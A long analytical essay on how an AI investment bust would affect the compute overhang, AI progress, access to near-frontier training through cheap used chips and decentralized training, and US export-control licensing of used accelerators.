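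When investment recovered, AI developers could outbid those users. This would increase the computing power available for training large models without increasing the number of chips in use. The shift could happen quickly, but it would take machines away from useful work, including other AI research.

A ban also ends on a particular date, when every developer can restart. Investors come back at different times and probably start with the safest borrowers, so the recovery from a bust should be more gradual.

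### A two-year bust in numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative assumptions. Suppose the world's installed accelerators have a total computing power of 100 when the bust begins, and that without a bust this total would grow 2.5-fold a year. Owners retire 15% of it each year. Without a bust, the first year's retirements would leave 85, so chipmakers would have to ship 165 to bring the total to 250.

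In the bust they ship only a quarter of that, about 41, in each of two years:

base next year = 0.85 × base this year + 41.

The base reaches 126 after one year and 149 after two. Without a bust it would have reached 625.

Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by this gain. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they are nine times as good after two years. Effective compute would then be 13 times its starting level with a bust (1.49 × 9) and 56 times without one (6.25 × 9), so the bust would leave about a quarter of the effective compute there would otherwise have been.

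Now suppose half the base is idle at the end of the two years, leaving about 74 in use. Switching everything back on doubles active compute. At the old growth rate, compute doubled about every nine months (log 2 ÷ log 2.5 = 0.76 years), so the restart adds nine months' worth of growth in the time it takes to reconnect and test the machines.

That would be a sudden jump, but it would only bring active compute to 149, a level that continued growth would have reached about five months into the bust. Hardware would still be about 19 months behind trend. By contrast, after a ban that left chip sales untouched, switching on an idle half of capacity would bring active compute to 625, back on trend.

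Half the base is also a lot of hardware to idle. Of the 149 left at the end, about 72 would be chips that were already in service when the bust began, so owners would have to turn off all of those and a few newer ones, or a mix of old and new chips with the same total power.

### Which assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares effective compute at the end of the bust, assuming every chip is in use, to what it would have been without a bust.

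| Change | Base after the bust | Base without a bust | Effective compute, share of no-bust level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 149 | 625 | 24% |
| Owners retire 5% a year | 166 | 625 | 27% |
| Owners retire 30% a year | 126 | 625 | 20% |
| Chipmakers ship nothing | 72 | 625 | 12% |
| Chipmakers ship half the first-year level | 225 | 625 | 36% |
| The bust lasts one year | 126 | 250 | 51% |
| The bust lasts four years | 184 | 3,906 | 5% |
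| The base would have doubled each year | 125 | 400 | 31% |
| Algorithms only double each year in the bust | 149 | 625 | 11% |

For a hardware overhang, the length of the bust matters most, followed by how many new chips keep arriving and how fast algorithms improve. How quickly old chips wear out hardly matters. In an industry growing this fast, most of the computing power the world would have had two years later without a bust would have come from chips not yet built when it began.

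A larger idle share would make the jump in active compute bigger, but the total would still be 149. If 20% of the base were idle, switching it on would equal about three months of growth at the earlier rate. If 80% were idle, which is the highest estimate for China's new data centers in early 2025, active compute would rise fivefold, equal to 21 months of growth.

### What slower compute growth does to AI progress

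The assumption that algorithmic efficiency would keep tripling every year is probably too generous, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this dependence in a model of AI progress. It measures progress by the time horizon reported by METR, a research organization. An AI model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to complete the software tasks that the AI completes in half of its attempts.

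The model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, which describes how quickly algorithms improve, E is the compute used for experiments and λ sets how much adding experiments helps. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as algorithms improve.

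If experiment compute keeps growing at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. If F is also a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate also halves the horizon's.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that it had grown about as steadily as METR's horizons. They also examined two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. After adjusting for how efficiently each model had used that compute, they found that a single slope explained about 95% of the variation in horizons within each family. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the curve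 seems to flatten a little at the top.

One illustration uses OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which its compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays would be longer still, with one-week tasks arriving seven years late instead of two.

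These dates now look too late. The paper uses horizons that double every seven months, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At close to that pace, AI could handle one-month tasks before OpenAI's planned slowdown began. The acceleration is also hard to reconcile with the model's assumption of steady growth in both compute and horizons, unless compute growth sped up by a similar amount.

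The proportional rule also breaks down in a deep bust. In the example, active compute falls from 100 to 74, which under the rule would mean that algorithms get worse. Under the original equation they keep improving but more slowly, which is more sensible. Suppose λ and β both equal 1, algorithms are improving at a threefold yearly rate when the bust begins, and experiment compute stays flat after that. Algorithms then gain the same amount each year instead of multiplying, so after two years they are about 3.2 times as good as at the start, rather than nine times. Even with every chip back in use, effective compute would be less than five times its starting level, and about 8% of what it would have been without the bust.

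### How quickly could developers catch up?

A developer forced to wait can make up time only if it restarts with more computing power than it had when it stopped. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect for a deliberate pause. It assumes that compute doubles every six months, whether or not the developer is using it to improve its models, and that research speed grows with the square root of compute. After a 12-month pause, the developer has four times as much compute and does research twice as fast.

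If the pause comes at the start, the next milestone arrives a year late. But Gan's equations imply that the final milestone, originally due in month 18, arrives only about five months late, so the developer recovers more than half of the lost time.

A bust removes most of this advantage. In the earlier example, the installed base grows by only 26% in the first year. Under the same square-root rule, a developer whose compute grew at the same rate as the base would restart about 12% faster after one year and about 22% faster after two.

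Gan also asks whether catching up is dangerous. He separates the risk of using a powerful model, which builds up month by month, from the risk of each advance to a stronger model. The distinction comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, and Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use a similar one in a 2026 paper. If an advance carries the same risk however quickly it happens, a fast catch-up can reduce the total risk, because the developer spends less time at the most dangerous levels.

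In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieves nothing. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the model in use during the pause is already dangerous. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't treat it as an estimate of the real risk.

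The result holds only if speed is not dangerous in itself. Gan cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who note that a fast catch-up could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project worries that if countries agreed to leave some of their chips unused, capability could jump when the agreement ended, and Bostrom (2026) counts a compute overhang as one way a pause could do harm. Both warnings are about deliberate pauses, and would apply to a bust only to the extent that it left a large stock of unused chips, which is less likely to build up when few new ones are arriving.

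Developers could also use their extra compute for safety. After a year's wait in Gan's scenario, a lab can keep to its original schedule using one eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half, and use the rest to make its models safer. If its compute had grown by only 26%, as in the bust, it would still need about 40% for capability research, so it would have little extra compute for either speed or safety.

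### Have other technologies caught up after a pause?

Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a technology that had improved steadily, stopped for some outside reason, and then quickly returned to its old trend. The graphs came from a database with 135 entries on costs and production and from 21 case studies by AI Impacts. The closest match he found was the land speed record.

Progress on the land speed record stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and didn't properly resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, which private buyers could get from the late 1950s. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, then stalled again without quite reaching the old trend. Few people were spending much money on the record, which may be why nobody had used a jet engine sooner.

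Optical fiber's graph looked most like an overhang, because performance leveled off and then jumped back to trend. But the cause was technical, since one new generation of fiber systems needed three changes at once. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts, each following a new design. Alcohol was actually banned in the United States and then legalized again, but Heninger found no cost data for it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

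In the comments on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies* on the forum LessWrong, several readers disagreed with his conclusion. One pointed to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warship building between the world wars while aircraft kept improving. Counting a small aircraft carrier as 30% of a large one, he found that the US fleet grew from 7.3 carriers to 61.2 during the Second World War. Heninger checked the tonnage figures for several navies and found them too unreliable to use. Another reader replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. This seems right, and something similar could happen in AI if a government suddenly decided it needed much more of it.

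Nuclear power is a closer parallel to a bust. Heninger notes that its supporters think looser rules might make reactors ten times cheaper, while simply extending the 1960s trend would imply reactors about a million times cheaper. One reader replied that better reactor designs are waiting to be used, so some catch-up is likely. But he expected it to start slowly, because the industry would first have to rebuild its workforce and suppliers. AI companies and chipmakers could face the same problem after a long slump.

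Another objection is that AI may be unusual. One reader of AI Impacts argued that most technologies improve through research on the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason to take overhangs seriously after a ban, but a weaker one after a bust that also cuts spending on chips.

Heninger's search of several hundred graphs is limited evidence. Very few of the technologies had stopped for an outside reason, so an overhang had very few chances to appear. The fiber bust of 2001 may be more informative because it was an investment bust. The cheap capacity it left behind didn't make internet traffic grow faster.

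Some of Heninger's explanations also apply to a bust. Venture capital moves elsewhere when investors lose faith in a technology, and skilled people change careers. The money may return quickly, but replacing the people takes longer. His other main explanation, that governments rarely lift a ban completely, doesn't apply.

### Old chips, powered shells and chip factories

Idle chips are the fastest source of extra computing power, but they can be switched on only once. In the example, they add 74. A year of chip production would add 165 at the level expected before the bust, compared with 41 at the bust level. If chipmakers could return to the higher level at once, the extra 124 a year would exceed the idle chips' contribution in about seven months.

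Whether they could do so depends on what happens to their factories during the bust. A plant running at a quarter of its capacity can probably increase production much sooner than a company can build a new one. Some production lines could make chips for phones or cars in the meantime. But lines that make parts only for AI accelerators might close, and their owners might sell the equipment and lay off the engineers.

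Old sites would also help, because they already have power and can take new chips as soon as they arrive, without a wait of years for a grid connection. If new chips did twice as much work per kilowatt, the electricity that supplied the idle 74 could supply 149 instead. The site would then contribute as much to the recovery as the old chips inside it.

Adding computing power with new chips requires both factories to make them and shells with power to run them. Developers who needed computing power in the first few months would therefore use old chips, but after a year or two most of the growth should come from new ones.

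The old chips could even delay that growth. Companies would want to fully use the machines they had before ordering more, an effect economists associate with a capital overhang. Part of the sudden jump in active compute might then replace chips that companies would otherwise have ordered the following year.

To return to the old trend within three years, the installed base would have to quadruple every year. In the first year, chipmakers would have to ship about 470, more than eleven times the bust level and almost three times what they would have shipped in the first year without a bust. Making up two lost years at once would be expensive. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, includes extra costs for adding computing capacity or other capital quickly.

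### Would cheap chips speed up research?

A bust could shift AI research toward experiments. A large training run needs thousands of matching chips for months, and investors willing to pay for them before there is anything to sell. Many experiments are smaller and can run on older machines. Renting 1,000 H100s for a week would cost about $536,000 at the late-November 2026 price of $3.19 per chip per hour. A 58% fall in rents would cut that to about $225,000.

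Labs wouldn't gain much compute for experiments by canceling their large training runs. Whitfill and colleagues assume, from an Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI, that training uses about a tenth of research and development compute. If the rest goes to experiments, a lab that canceled its training run would have about 11% more compute for experiments. It could gain more by renting cheap chips or using chips it no longer needed to serve customers.

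Experiments also need people to design them. In an extension of their model, Whitfill and colleagues include researchers as well as compute, with weights from an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

research input = (experiment compute)^0.33 × (researchers)^0.67.

Under this formula, doubling the compute raises research input by about 26%. If the lab also lost 30% of its researchers because of the bust, the gain would disappear. Cheap chips are more likely to speed up research at organizations that can keep their staff, such as universities and hyperscalers, than at a startup that has run out of money.

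Even a reduced amount of research could matter a great deal. Suppose that near the end of the bust, someone discovered how to get the same results with a tenth of the compute. Once developers adopted the method, every working chip would be ten times as useful, whereas switching on the idle half of the chips would only double active compute. This would be the overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described, in which the hardware already exists when the software arrives.

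The case for a large jump becomes much stronger if AI systems can do the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even with a fixed amount of hardware. Idle chips could then run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, so the loss of human staff would matter much less. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming that experiment compute limits progress and labor, whether human or AI, does not. If they are right, AI researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas, and a bust that had cut chip production for two years would still be slowing them down.

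## Would cheap used chips let many more actors train near-frontier models?

Cheaper computing helps small AI developers, but it helps the largest ones too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects. The access effect lets more people afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect lets everyone train a better model for the same money. In their formal model,

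performance = f(g(money)),

where g turns money into arithmetic operations and f turns operations into performance. Cheaper or better chips improve g, and better algorithms improve f.

For example, training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But by then the leading developers had moved on to large language models that cost millions to train. Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to keep reaching new capabilities first, except on tasks with a performance ceiling, where extra computing power eventually stops helping and smaller developers can catch up.

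### What changes when a bust lowers the price

A bust lowers the price of chips but doesn't improve their performance. It also takes away much of the money developers would have spent on them, so whether many more actors could train near-frontier models depends on who loses the most funding.

Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The notation 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. The table compares a developer that spends $1 billion renting H100s for a run with one that spends $20 million. Both use 40% of the chips' top speed. Engineers also call this percentage utilization, but it is different from the share of hours that customers pay for.

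| Situation | $1 billion developer | $20 million developer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of $3.19 an hour, as in November 2026 | 4.5e26 FLOP | 8.9e24 FLOP | 50 |
| Rents fall 80% | 2.2e27 | 4.5e25 | 50 |
| The large developer's budget also falls 80% | 4.5e26 | 4.5e25 | 10 |
| The small developer's budget falls 80% instead | 2.2e27 | 8.9e24 | 250 |

If both budgets stay the same, the large developer can still use 50 times as much computing power. The gap narrows only if large developers lose a larger share of their budgets than small ones do. OpenAI and Anthropic could lose a lot of funding, while Google and Meta have other income. A university with a fixed grant would gain, but a startup whose investors had left might not be able to train anything.

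The leaders also already use a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A leader that couldn't afford any new chips could still move some of its existing ones from other work to a training run, as long as it kept paying its cloud providers.

The access effect should therefore be stronger in a deep bust that stops the leaders from increasing their spending. They had increased it quickly, from at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. In a milder bust that mainly ruined neoclouds and startups, the performance effect would probably outweigh the access effect.

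An 80% fall in rents would cut the cost of training a model by about as much as a year of normal progress. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, as in the earlier example of a two-year bust, the cost of reaching a given performance falls by about 76% a year. An 80% fall in rents would then bring a model within a small developer's budget about 13 months early. The gain would be smaller if the bust also slowed research, and it would disappear if rents recovered before the developer could use the cheaper chips.

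### Three training runs on two clusters

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2e25 FLOP to train GPT-4, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5e26. Frontier-adjacent compute means enough computing power for a training run at least a tenth as large as the largest publicly estimated one. The threshold is therefore about 5e25 FLOP, which a run the size of GPT-4's no longer reaches.

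The time a run takes is

FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed × share of top speed used).

An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, and an H100 can do 989 trillion. The table shows the formula's results for the 9,600 A100s listed on eBay in October 2026 and for a cluster of 20,000 H100s, again assuming the chips run at 40% of top speed.

| Training run | 9,600 A100s | 20,000 H100s | H100 rent at $3.19 an hour | H100 rent after an 80% fall |
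|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2e25) | 193 days | 29 days | $45 million | $9 million |
| Frontier-adjacent threshold (5e25) | 1.3 years | 73 days | $112 million | $22 million |
| Grok 4 (5e26) | 13 years | 2 years | $1.1 billion | $224 million |

Training one model for 13 years would make little sense because, as Epoch AI points out in its work on training times, a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the owner of the A100s could wait 2.4 years, train for 11 months, and have an equally good model after 3.3 years without buying new chips.

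Rents couldn't stay much more than 80% below November's level, because an 80% fall would leave an H100 earning $0.64 an hour, and running one in rented space costs about $0.50 under the assumptions used earlier. Even if rents fell to that running cost, the 5e25 run would cost $18 million.

The 40% assumption may be too high for an inexperienced team. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for two Chinese companies using H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At 25%, the 5e25 run would take 117 days and cost $179 million at November's rent, or $36 million after the fall in rents. On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, about 30% fewer than the 40% assumption implies. Epoch puts the cost at $490 million, partly because it assumes a rent of only about $2 an hour.

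The leaders are probably further ahead than these numbers show. The developers of 2026's closed frontier models don't publish their training compute, and there are no reliable public estimates of it. Epoch found that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs grew about fivefold a year from 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use around 5e27 FLOP, and the $112 million run would be 1% of its size. Growth may have been slower, since developers also need chips to serve customers.

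The number of developers near the old frontier would grow even without a bust. Based on earlier trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, though there would be fewer developers than models because some companies would train several. A bust would add to the number of developers only if it lowered the price of computing enough to make up for all the new chips that companies would otherwise have bought.

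### Renting new chips is often cheaper than owning old ones

Someone who wants to train one model might do better to rent a cluster than to buy one. The A100s on eBay cost $59.7 million, and running them for the 193 days of a GPT-4-sized run would cost another $15 million. Renting 20,000 H100s for a month would cost $45 million at November's price. The buyer would still own the A100s afterward, but they would be worth less.

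A bust makes A100s less competitive with H100s. After an 80% fall in rental prices, the same run would cost $9 million on rented H100s, while even free A100s would cost $15 million to run in rented space. The A100s would be worth having only for an owner with cheap power and an empty data hall, or one with years of smaller jobs to do.

Cheap rent helps only if somebody will rent out enough matching chips for two or three months. By December 2026, such rentals had started to get easier to find. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying The Information, reports that an executive at an AI service company saw multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fall by 30–40% in a few weeks. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and only 23% wanted to buy. Some of the sellers were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent. These are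 scattered reports, and on-demand rents had fallen much less, with Ornn's B200 price down 8.8% between November 8 and 24.

Renting out chips could give more developers access to computing power than selling them would. In a year, a cluster of 20,000 H100s could complete five training runs of 5e25 FLOP each, one for each of five tenants. If one tenant bought the cluster, the other four would have to find computing power elsewhere.

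### What cheap chips don't come with

**Networking.** Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips in a normal training run update each other several times a second. The eBay cluster comes with network cards, but its buyer would have to rebuild the connections between the racks after moving them. Its A100s have only 40 gigabytes of memory each, Tom's Hardware reports, half as much as a standard H100. A large model therefore has to be split among more chips, which adds to the network traffic.

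Even a fast network limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that with existing technology, moving data would make three-month runs inefficient above about 2e28 FLOP. That is 400 times the frontier-adjacent threshold, so a small developer would run out of money for cables and switches long before reaching that limit.

**Power.** The 20,000 H100s need about 28 megawatts and the A100s about 8. A buyer has to find this power, which a tenant gets with the chips. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A 28-megawatt site would take about fifteen months to supply that much.

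**Engineers.** At the failure rate of the 3,000-GPU cluster described earlier, one of the 20,000 H100s would fail every eight and a half hours, or about 200 times during the 73-day run. The team needs software that saves the run's progress and restarts it quickly, and engineers who can tell a broken chip from a mistake in the training method. A bust could make such engineers easier to hire if the leading labs laid them off, which is one of the few ways it would help a newcomer besides lowering prices.

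**Data.** A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The most efficient 5e25 run would then train a model with about 650 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. Developers can get that much text from public web collections, but they also need better material for the later stages of training, such as solved problems and examples written by experts. Some of this material belongs to companies that won't share it.

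**Failed experiments.** Before a long run, developers test many training methods at a smaller scale. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. The last two columns below show how much total computing a developer would need for the 5e25 run if it divided its spending the same way.

| Company | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending | Total at $3.19 an hour | Total after an 80% fall |
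|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $1.2 billion | $233 million |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $911 million | $182 million |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $496 million | $99 million |

A follower might need less, because it can learn from the leaders' publications or train on their models' answers. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, and Anthropic accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai is also a follower, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it comes from only three companies.

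Grok 4 suggests that computing power alone may not give a developer a much better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some people suspect that xAI lacked training methods that other labs had worked out through experiments.

After learning from text, a modern model goes through **reinforcement learning**, in which it practices on problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Chips also run less efficiently during this stage, because the model spends most of the time writing attempts. Denain and Wu assume in their main description that chips run at 5–20% of top speed. At 10%,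 each operation takes four times as many chip-hours as in the examples above.

### Could many small owners pool their chips?

A bust might leave several medium-sized clusters in different cities instead of one large one. As with China's scattered centers, the connections between cities would probably be too slow for ordinary training, but newer methods need much less communication. In these methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the other sites a summary of its changes.

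Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues used this approach in *Covenant-72B* (2026) to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Each participant trained for 30 steps before sharing its changes. It then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, rounded to two bits each, and saved the rest to add to later updates. This made each update more than 146 times smaller. On the 10-gigabit line in the earlier example, participants would wait about two seconds every 30 steps, plus the time to download everyone else's changes, instead of 160 seconds at every step.

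Anyone with access to a server with at least eight B200s, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, could join or leave the Covenant run. A program tested whether each participant's changes improved the model and selected which ones to include. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text in a normal data center, scored 65.6%, but it dates from 2023.

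The Covenant run used about 5e23 FLOP, roughly one hundredth of the frontier-adjacent threshold and one thousandth of what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) had found the same thousandfold gap a few months earlier. It calculated that the compute used in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest ordinary runs. At those rates, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts they will do so this decade.

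Recent growth looks slower than 20-fold a year. Covenant used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, a similar project that finished in late 2024, so growth between them was roughly fivefold a year. Two projects are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in this comparison that internet training was catching up by 2026.

According to Epoch, the main obstacle is collecting enough chips. It notes that Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, could have done about 2e25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A GPT-4-sized training run would therefore need one of the largest volunteer efforts ever, and every machine would have to be suited to AI. Cheap idle clusters could help, since their owners might contribute them for a small payment or a share in the finished model.

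Training across a few fairly large sites is much easier than training across thousands of small ones. Epoch cites research in which splitting a run among eight groups of machines had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. At that rate, eight sites with 2,500 H100s each would need about 110 days to match the 73-day run and would cost $34 million after an 80% fall in rents. Nobody has shown that this works at 5e25 FLOP. If the same trend held, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a single site.

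The largest companies could also link their own sites with dedicated fiber. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. If linking sites became common, an isolated data center would be more useful to a hyperscaler, which might outbid a small developer for it.

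### Running and adapting other people's models

Most organizations don't need to train a large model from scratch. They can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it or train it a little further on their own data. This takes far less computing power and suits older chips better.

For example, Lidin and colleagues trained their finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. That took about 6.4e21 FLOP, or 4,500 H100-hours at 40% of top speed. The table compares the cost of this extra training with the cost of the original training at the same efficiency.

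| Task with a 72-billion-parameter model | H100-hours | At $3.19 an hour | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train it from scratch | 334,000 | $1.1 million | $213,000 |
| Teach it to follow instructions | 4,500 | $14,300 | $2,900 |

A university group with $50,000 could afford to run the smaller task three times at November's rent and 17 times after the drop in rents. The extra runs would let it repeat an experiment with different data or check whether a result was a fluke. Each run would take three days on 64 H100s, and many failed neoclouds would have a cluster of that size to rent out.

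Running an open model is cheaper still. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) puts the cost on rented hardware at $0.12–0.35 per million output tokens if the machines are always busy. A small user with long gaps between requests would pay more per token. Ornn sells data on GPU prices and argues that open models keep older chips useful, so it has some interest in reporting low costs.

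Reinforcement learning may also suit scattered chips. Machines in different places can attempt problems using a slightly outdated copy of the model, while a central group of chips trains the model on the results. In INTELLECT-2, an earlier project described by Epoch, more than 800 machines generated attempts, and this took four times as much computing power as the training.

Open models make training from scratch unnecessary for many purposes. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and is based on test scores, so the current lag in everyday use could be longer. Even if the lag were a year, a small developer would be better off adapting an open model than spending $22 million on its own 5e25 run, unless it needed full control over the training data.

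A bust could eventually make open models a weaker option, because the companies that publish them also have to pay to train them. Models that are already public would remain available, but new ones might arrive less often, even as the chips to run them became cheaper.

### The case for wider access

The best argument for wider access is that more people could study AI without a company's permission. Researchers outside the leading labs can look inside an open model and retrain it to see what changes. They can also test claims that a company has no reason to question. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to explore a broader range of uses than businesses do. Cheap computing would let outside researchers run more of these studies, including studies of how to make models safer.

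Critics can reply that the most important models would still be closed. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, as Pilz and colleagues expect, outside researchers need access to those models more than they need chips. Cheap chips would still have some benefit, because a method for finding hidden behavior in an open model may also work on a closed one, and the closed model's owner could try it.

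More developers could also mean more competition. In 2023, several companies had small models that beat GPT-4 at particular tasks in areas such as finance and coding, though GPT-4 was better overall. Cheap chips would make more projects like these affordable. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can keep its customers by building its model into products they already use. In a market such as securities trading, even a slightly better model could win most of the profit. Competition would probably increase much more in specialized services than among the few companies with the strongest general models.

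### The case against it

Governments can monitor AI development more easily when only a few companies have enough chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, describes large data centers as easy to detect and therefore attractive places to apply rules. A bust could spread their chips among more owners. Debt-dependent owners probably held 1.5 to 3 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, enough for 75 to 150 clusters the size of the 20,000-H100 example. The actual number of clusters would be much smaller, because many of those chips are in small clusters or are of different types.

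A cluster of that size is hard to hide because it uses as much power as a small town. If the developer rents it, the cloud provider can also check who the customer is and stop a suspicious job. But a provider close to bankruptcy might not ask many questions of a customer who pays in advance, so oversight could get worse in a bust even if the number of large clusters didn't change.

Training over the internet would be harder to monitor, since no single site would look unusual. Epoch says many proposals for regulating AI assume such training will stay far behind the frontier. With a thousandfold gap, rules for the largest runs can still cover the most capable models. But those rules would miss smaller models, which matters if a model trained with 5e23 FLOP can already do serious harm.

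The most serious worry is misuse. Pilz and colleagues argue that once a leading model gains a dangerous ability, society has limited time to prepare before the ability spreads to criminals or careless developers. By the estimate above, an 80% fall in rents could shorten this period by about a year. Governments might have used that year to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or software companies to fix flaws that the new models could find.

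People who want to cause harm rarely need to train a large model, though. They can download one, and running it is already cheap at Ornn's prices. Publishing a model's parameters spreads its abilities immediately and can't be undone, so decisions about which models to publish probably matter more for misuse than the price of chips. Cheap chips would still help attackers who need to run many copies of a model at once, since the same money would pay for five times as many copies.

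Defenders would benefit from lower prices too, and the leading developers could use their stronger models to find software flaws before attackers did. Pilz and colleagues consider this a real advantage in cybersecurity but warn that it may fail in biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for something a weaker one helped create. They add that a voluntary pause in AI development works best while only a few developers have the dangerous ability. If a bust let several more developers gain that ability, all of them would have to agree to stop.

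## Can governments decide who gets the hardware?

The US government can block many foreign sales of used accelerators, because its export rules cover a chip for as long as it works. The government has much less control over who buys or rents these chips inside the United States.

### Which sales need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, an A100 about 5,000 and a B200 about 36,000. Exporting any of the three to some destinations requires a license.

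The rules apply to chips of any age. They cover a first export, a later shipment between foreign countries, and a change of user or use within a foreign country. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It added license requirements for five countries where the Commerce Department sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as a sixth, with different exceptions.

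| Who gets the used chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| A buyer who keeps them in the US | No |
| A Japanese or German company | Usually not, but the seller must check who will use them |
| A company in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Yes, unless it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US |
| A company in the United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless only preapproved companies take part |
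| A company in China or Macau | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company elsewhere outside the US | Yes |

The rules for Chinese companies also cover those from about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has reviewed some chip exports to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The A100, H100 and H200 fall below both limits, while the B200 exceeds both. Officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, though some may not have shipped.

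Secondhand sellers would find this route much harder. Under the policy published in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half of what US customers have received, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment. Pillsbury adds that the exporter must report how many units have gone to US customers and show that the sale won't delay American orders. Nvidia has those numbers, but a lender holding a few thousand seized H100s doesn't. The policy also covers only exports from the United States, so used chips already in Malaysia don't seem to qualify.

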